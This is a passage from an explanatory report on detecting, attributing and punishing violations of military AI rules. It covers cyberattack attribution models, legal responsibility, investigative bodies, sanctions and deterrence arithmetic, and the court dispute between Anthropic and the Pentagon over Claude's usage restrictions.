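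In a hypothetical case with two suspects, A and B, and no false alarms, a certain clue appears in 60% of B's attacks but only 30% of A's. If the two are equally likely to attack, the clue makes B's guilt 67% likely (0.6 ÷ 0.9), so the defender punishes B. If A becomes four times as likely to attack as B, the same clue makes B's guilt only 33% likely (0.6 ÷ 1.8) and A's 67% likely. B then has more reason to attack too, because A would probably be blamed. Sandeep Baliga, who helped create the model, gave an American example in Kellogg Insight's *How Governments Can Better Defend Themselves Against Cyberattacks* (2018): "anybody can hack us and we would think it's likely Russia".

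Attackers can exploit uncertainty about who is responsible by impersonating another state. American officials say that Russian military hackers used North Korean internet addresses when they attacked the 2018 Winter Olympics. In one model, the most attractive states to impersonate are aggressive ones whose attacks are easy to detect and identify.

Baliga and colleagues find that four improvements always strengthen deterrence or at least never weaken it:

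- detecting more attacks, if the defender can always identify who carried out the additional ones;
- detecting more attacks without changing how well the defender identifies the attackers;
- reducing false alarms;
- missing an attack altogether when the alternative is evidence too weak to justify punishing the real attacker.

The last of these seems odd, but weak evidence about one state's attack can make the defender doubt similar evidence against another.

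Better information can also lead to more attacks. In one hypothetical example, Israel attacks Iran at 80% of its opportunities and Saudi Arabia does so at 50%. Iran then learns to detect every Israeli attack, but a third of them now look Saudi. Iran becomes too unsure who is responsible to punish either country, so both attack at every opportunity. In another example, the defender discovers a piece of code that appears in a quarter of one attacker's operations. When the code is missing, the defender begins to suspect a false alarm and retaliates less often, so the attacker strikes at a third of its opportunities instead of a quarter.

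A defender does better if it can commit in advance to retaliating, because after an attack it is tempted to hold back. But it should not promise a harsher response to every signal, and it may do better to respond less when the evidence is especially ambiguous.

The model fits AI-enabled cyberattacks well and drone warfare less well. In most wars each side knows who is attacking it, so a state is less able to hide behind another. Hiding is easier when several outside powers arm the same factions, as in Libya. The model also covers only uncertainty about who attacked, not about whether a person or a machine chose the target.

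The warning about missing clues probably applies to military AI too. If investigators expected an autonomous drone to lack an antenna, an army could fit a dummy one, and investigators might wrongly clear the army. The model also assumes that the defender will want to punish an attacker once it is sure enough. But American officials knew that Iraq was using gas and still helped Iraq, so better evidence would not have been enough.

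### Why guilt is harder to prove than state responsibility

A state cannot escape responsibility by blaming its software. Under Article 4 of the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility, the conduct of a state's organs, including its armed forces, counts as the state's own. An accuser who can show that an army launched a drone therefore does not have to show which person or program aimed it. Whether a human controlled the drone still matters if the rule requires human control.

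Proxies' actions are harder to attribute to a state. As *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* explains, Article 8 covers groups outside the state and applies the strict "effective control" test that the International Court of Justice set in *Nicaragua v. United States*. Even equipping a group and selecting its targets did not meet that test. A state that gave autonomous drones to a militia could thus avoid responsibility for particular attacks, although supplying the drones might break other rules.

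Criminal courts try individuals, and they usually have to prove what the accused knew or intended. A commander can be liable for failing to prevent crimes by subordinates, but a drone cannot commit a crime. Even if courts extended the doctrine to machines, they would have to decide how much warning a commander needed. In the case of the Bosnian Croat commander Tihomir Blaškić, appeal judges at the Yugoslavia tribunal rejected negligence as a basis for liability. They held that a commander must have had information that put him on notice of crimes, and that knowing of some low risk was not enough. The Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court also covers military commanders who "should have known", but an autonomous weapon may give no warning before it hits the wrong target.

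The case is easier if the commander knew what the weapon would do. Suppose a commander said that the drones would kill everything they saw, as Kokhanovskyy did of the test near Chasiv Yar. If the drones then killed civilians, a prosecutor could use the statement as evidence of what the commander knew.

Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, calls for rules that reach beyond individual intent. The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof has proposed one such approach, "war torts", which would make the state liable for the harm even if no person was guilty of a crime. This would help victims but might deter officers less than the prospect of prison. ICRC's *Contemporary accomplices* (2026) considers whether suppliers of AI targeting systems could be liable for war crimes. The International Criminal Court cannot try companies, so prosecutors would have to charge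 individual executives or engineers and prove their state of mind.

### Who could investigate

| Investigator | Access | Speed | Credibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty body | Sites and sealed records, if its members agree; little in other states | Months to years, judging by the OPCW | Potentially the highest, if no single state can block its work |
| UN panel or mission | Witnesses and public evidence; the accused can refuse to help | About seven months for Minab and a year for Libya | Fairly high, though the accused may reject its findings |
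| National agencies | Intercepts, satellites, captured weapons and their own forces' logs | Often days or weeks | Low among rivals, especially if the evidence stays secret |
| NGOs and journalists | Leaks, witnesses, videos and sometimes wreckage | Days to years | Depends on their record and how much evidence they publish |

Only a treaty body could routinely check sealed records, but no such body is expected after the November 2026 CCW conference. According to Uppsala University (2026), states concluded 17 agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s.

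National agencies are fast, and only they can see their own side's logs. But that access also makes them poor judges of their own forces, and they can keep their findings from the public, as the Pentagon has done with its inquiry into Minab. Legislatures could provide a check, but *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* found that at most one of the six democratic oversight bodies it examined could lawfully receive notice of an autonomous cyber operation within 72 hours of its approval. The laws that give these bodies access to secrets often exclude specific ongoing operations. The paper recommends closed sessions in which oversight bodies can question the officials who reviewed an operation, because a false story is harder to sustain under questioning than in a written summary, though it identifies no direct test of that idea.

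NGOs can gather some of the evidence without waiting for a treaty. Gubrud and Altmann want an equivalent of Landmine Monitor for autonomous weapons, alongside an official body. Such a monitor could collect wreckage reports and compare incidents, though it could not make an army open its files.

Governments could also share physical evidence now. Ukraine could let laboratories in countries outside the war examine the computer from Zaporizhzhia, much as Swedish and Swiss laboratories tested the liquid from an Iraqi bomb in 1984. These outside laboratories would not have Russia's logs, but they could check whether the software was able to find a propane tank by itself.

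## What punishment would be needed to deter violations

If outside laboratories proved that the Zaporizhzhia drone had chosen its own target, other governments would still have to decide whether to punish Russia, and how severely. The less likely a state thinks punishment is, the heavier the penalty must be to deter it.

### An illustration of the required penalty

Suppose, hypothetically, that a state would gain 7 units of benefit from an attack that breaks a rule on military AI. Other governments will punish the state only if they detect the attack, trace it to the state, show that it broke the rule, and agree to act. If the probabilities of these steps are 0.9, 0.9, 0.5 and 0.5, each assuming that the earlier steps succeeded, the overall chance of punishment is about 0.20. The state then expects to lose only a fifth of the threatened penalty, so that penalty must be at least about 35 units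 to outweigh the gain.

| Situation | Detected | Traced | Breach shown | Punished | Overall chance | Penalty needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.20 | 35 |
| Better proof of the breach | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.36 | 19 |
| Better proof and more willingness to act | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.66 | 11 |
| Better proof, but a violator with powerful friends | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 192 |

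Sealed attack records like those Gubrud and Altmann propose would mainly raise the third figure, which alone would nearly halve the required penalty. But evidence cannot make up for governments' unwillingness to act. In the last row, they punish only one proven violation in twenty, so the penalty would still have to be 140 even if they detected, traced and proved every violation, and if they never punished the state, no amount of evidence would deter it.

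Willingness to punish matters even more over a long campaign. Each violation gives investigators another chance to prove that a state broke the rule, but a government that excused the first attack to protect an alliance usually has the same reason to excuse later ones, as the United States did with Iraq.

The steps are less separate in practice than in the table. Clear evidence can make inaction embarrassing, and OPCW members suspended Syria only after investigators had named its air force. The example also leaves out how long punishment takes. A leader who fears losing a war this month may care little about a penalty that arrives in five years, however large.

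### How often states punish violators

The fourth figure, 0.5, is probably too high for many violators. Erickson (2019), in *Punishing the violators?*, examined when states used economic sanctions and arms embargoes against governments that had violated security norms. States tended to impose sanctions in response to severe human rights abuse, armed conflict, nuclear weapons development and support for terrorism, but sanctions were still infrequent compared with violations.

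Erickson counted each pair of states, a possible punisher and a possible target, once per year. Economic sanctions were in force in about 14% of these cases between 1990 and 2005, and arms embargoes in about 9% between 1990 and 2010. Many of the possible targets had done nothing wrong, so these figures don't measure how often wrongdoing was punished.

Erickson explains the inconsistency through "metanorms" (norms about enforcing norms). States seem to accept that a government need not punish a violator if doing so would damage a valuable relationship. In the 1990s, for instance, Germany stopped arms sales to its NATO ally Turkey a few times over human rights violations, but only briefly and under pressure at home.

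Sanctions may deter more than such counts suggest, because when a threat works, there is no violation to punish. Erickson cites research by Nicholas Miller finding that the threat of American sanctions reduced the number of states seeking nuclear weapons. The threat was credible because many of those states depended on the United States.

### What each penalty costs and who can block it

| Penalty | What it has cost past targets | Who can block it |
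|---|---|---|
| Public blame | Embarrassment, and sometimes trouble with allies | Nobody can stop a single government, but bodies that work by consensus need every member |
| Loss of votes or seats | Syria lost its OPCW vote for five years, and Russia lost its council seat | A little over a third of voting members in the OPCW, or any member under a consensus rule |
| Arms embargoes and economic sanctions | Delays and higher prices, with severe losses only when many large economies took part | Any permanent member of the Security Council, or any EU country for EU sanctions |
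| Export controls | Iraq had to shut its mustard plant in 1986 for lack of one chemical | Other suppliers, smugglers and resellers |
| Criminal prosecution | Suspects risk arrest if they travel | The suspects' own government, by refusing to hand them over |
| Retaliation in kind | Potentially very heavy | Nobody, but the victim needs the same weapon and a willingness to use it |

Public blame and lost voting rights would rarely approach a penalty of 35. They would also be harder to arrange for military AI than for chemical weapons, because military AI has no treaty body that could suspend a violator.

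Arms embargoes can do more. The Harry Frank Guggenheim Foundation (2022) found that sanctions are most likely to succeed when they reduce the military capability of the parties to a civil war, especially alongside economic penalties. But sanctioned states can usually get what they need from third parties. An embargo also works only if the great powers care enough to enforce it. According to Econlib, the Security Council imposed mandatory sanctions thirteen times in the 1990s, compared with twice in all the decades before, but these were often just weakly enforced arms embargoes.

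Export controls on chips would affect some military AI systems much more than others. A few companies make the processors that large AI models need, so a supplier country could slow the development of software that ranks thousands of targets. Chip controls would do less to stop small drones like the one in Zaporizhzhia, which reportedly used a consumer computer. Controls on drone motors, batteries and cameras would depend heavily on China, which makes many of them. China has required export licences for some drone parts since 2023, but it is unlikely to use licensing to enforce a rule it has not accepted.

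Prosecution can target individuals without harming a whole population. The United States, Russia, China and Israel have not joined the International Criminal Court, but the court can try their citizens for crimes committed on the territory of a member such as Ukraine, which joined in January 2025. The United States has responded to the court's cases by sanctioning several of its judges.

Retaliation in kind deters only if the violator would rather neither side used the weapon than both did. That was plausible with gas in Europe in the Second World War, but it is less plausible with autonomous drones, since an army short of soldiers may prefer a war in which both sides use drones. Retaliating against civilians would also be illegal.

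A state that already faces heavy sanctions has less to lose by breaking another rule. The largest penalties on Russia are for invading Ukraine, so it would lose little more by using autonomous weapons there. Governments could reserve some penalties for the use of particular weapons, or offer to lift some existing ones if the state stops using those weapons, but either would mean less pressure over the war itself.

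### When the violator is a great power or its ally

The five permanent members of the Security Council can veto UN sanctions on themselves and their friends. They include the United States, Russia and China, three of the leading developers of military AI. Other countries could impose sanctions without the UN, but few could harm the American or Chinese economy without badly harming their own.

An ally of a great power is somewhat easier to punish, because its patron can threaten to withhold weapons, intelligence or money, but the patron is usually the state least willing to do so. It may act if doing nothing looks worse, as Russia did in 2013 when American air strikes threatened Assad.

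Smaller countries can still penalize a great power without anyone's permission. They can refuse to host its drones, delay joint operations, withhold intelligence or prosecute its officers if they visit. Yemen banned American drone strikes after 2002, and Dutch concerns about torture delayed a deployment to Afghanistan. Such penalties would not stop a superpower from using a weapon it thought it needed to win a war, but they might deter a use that offered only a small advantage, especially if several allies warned of them beforehand.

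### Anthropic's restrictions and the Pentagon

A company can also refuse to let an army use its AI in ways the company considers dangerous. The clearest test of such a refusal so far is the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon.

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by January 2026 the terms allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon had demanded the right to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two.

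On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept, or he would designate it a supply chain risk or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its technology, and Hegseth formally designated the company a supply chain risk on 3 March. The label more typically goes to companies with suspected ties to adversarial governments, according to *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'* (Croxton, 2026).

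The government mainly argues that commanders, not a vendor, should decide how to use a tool within the law. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes a memorandum by Under Secretary Emil Michael, who pointed out that Anthropic could alter Claude's guardrails. Michael also wrote that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad, which raised doubts about whether the company might disable its software. Anthropic suggested this was a misunderstanding. Thayer's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026), which supports the government, stresses the operational uncertainty when a vendor reserves control over lawful uses of essential technology. This is a reasonable concern, since soldiers could die if a supplier withdrew its software during an operation. The Pentagon has also said it does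 not intend to use Claude for either prohibited purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*.

Anthropic argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance AI makes possible. In a March statement, it said that operational decisions were the military's role and that the company's two exceptions concerned only broad areas of use. It had also offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier.

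The Pentagon had designated Anthropic under two laws, and the courts reached different conclusions about the two designations. On 27 August, the California court set aside the first. It found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for the company's public criticism and had denied it a fair process. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier to national security than any other "black box" model, and the court found it undisputed that Anthropic had no access to Claude once the Pentagon had deployed it.

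On 25 September, the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit upheld the second designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The law behind that designation defines supply chain risk more broadly. According to Bot Mutiny, the majority held that a supplier can pose such a risk without a bad motive, and that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version. It also found that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing a contract term, not for its views on AI. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had meant the law for subversion and deception, not for a contractor that openly enforces its restrictions. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, also thinks the majority misread Congress's intent.

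On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The case was still open in mid-November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Morse (2026) predicted on 20 November that the full court would probably agree to rehear it (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). The second designation remains in force.

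Whoever wins, Anthropic's restrictions were a weak means of enforcement. The company could not see how the Pentagon used Claude, so the chance of detection, in terms of the worked example, was low from the start. It also had no technical means of blocking a prohibited use. The Pentagon could also buy from another supplier, and Hegseth told Anthropic that many other vendors had never raised such concerns. A supplier's refusal would matter much more if all the leading suppliers refused the same use.

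So far Anthropic has borne the cost of the dispute. It gave the appeals court evidence that it could lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, according to the Clearinghouse. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic's petition warns that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from a trade association that supported Anthropic in court, says the decision leaves contractors more uncertain. If other companies conclude that asking for limits is dangerous, the Pentagon will have set a precedent for suppliers rather than states. But supplier restrictions are a poor substitute for law because companies can drop them, as Anthropic did with most of its own.

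### Why states may comply without punishment

Erickson found that violations of security norms remained rare even though punishment was infrequent. Fear of material penalties therefore cannot be the only reason states comply. Erickson suggests that keeping up relations with violators may even help, because other governments can then use persuasion and social pressure. However, violations may also be rare because states already wanted to do most of what the rules require.

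Armies have their own reasons to limit AI. A commander does not want drones that attack friendly troops or software that fails in bad weather. Domestic law can also restrain soldiers when no foreign government will act, because an officer who disobeys a national directive requiring human judgement risks losing their career and perhaps facing trial. But a government can rewrite its directives, as American presidents have repeatedly done with the limits on drone strikes.

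Training turns rules into habits that soldiers can follow under pressure, but it can spread looser habits just as well, as the reported changes to Ukraine's drone training suggest.

Reciprocity restrains an army that expects its enemy to copy whatever it does. This works only if each side can see whether the other is holding back. Checking this is much harder with autonomous weapons than with poison gas, so each army may suspect the other of cheating and stop holding back itself.

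### Which AI rules might enforce themselves

A rule is most likely to hold without punishment if breaking it mainly endangers the violator. The commitments to test military AI thoroughly, protect it against hacking and keep clear chains of command mostly fit that description. So does human control over nuclear weapons, which Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping endorsed in November 2024, because a mistaken launch could lead to the destruction of the country that made it. A government may still neglect even these rules if it is in a hurry or believes its enemy is ahead.

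Armies want to be able to switch off a malfunctioning weapon, but an off switch that works by radio is useless under the jamming that autonomous drones are meant to overcome. Limits on a weapon's area and operating time would protect an army's own troops if they were nearby. Deep in enemy territory, the same limits would mostly protect other people and would reduce the number of targets the army could hit.

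Without the threat of punishment, armies are unlikely to follow rules that require a person to approve every target, set a minimum time for each decision or give outside investigators access to attack records. Such rules slow an army down or expose its mistakes, and they mostly protect civilians and soldiers on the other side. An Israeli officer who took 20 seconds to approve a target identified by Lavender was in little danger if the system was wrong.
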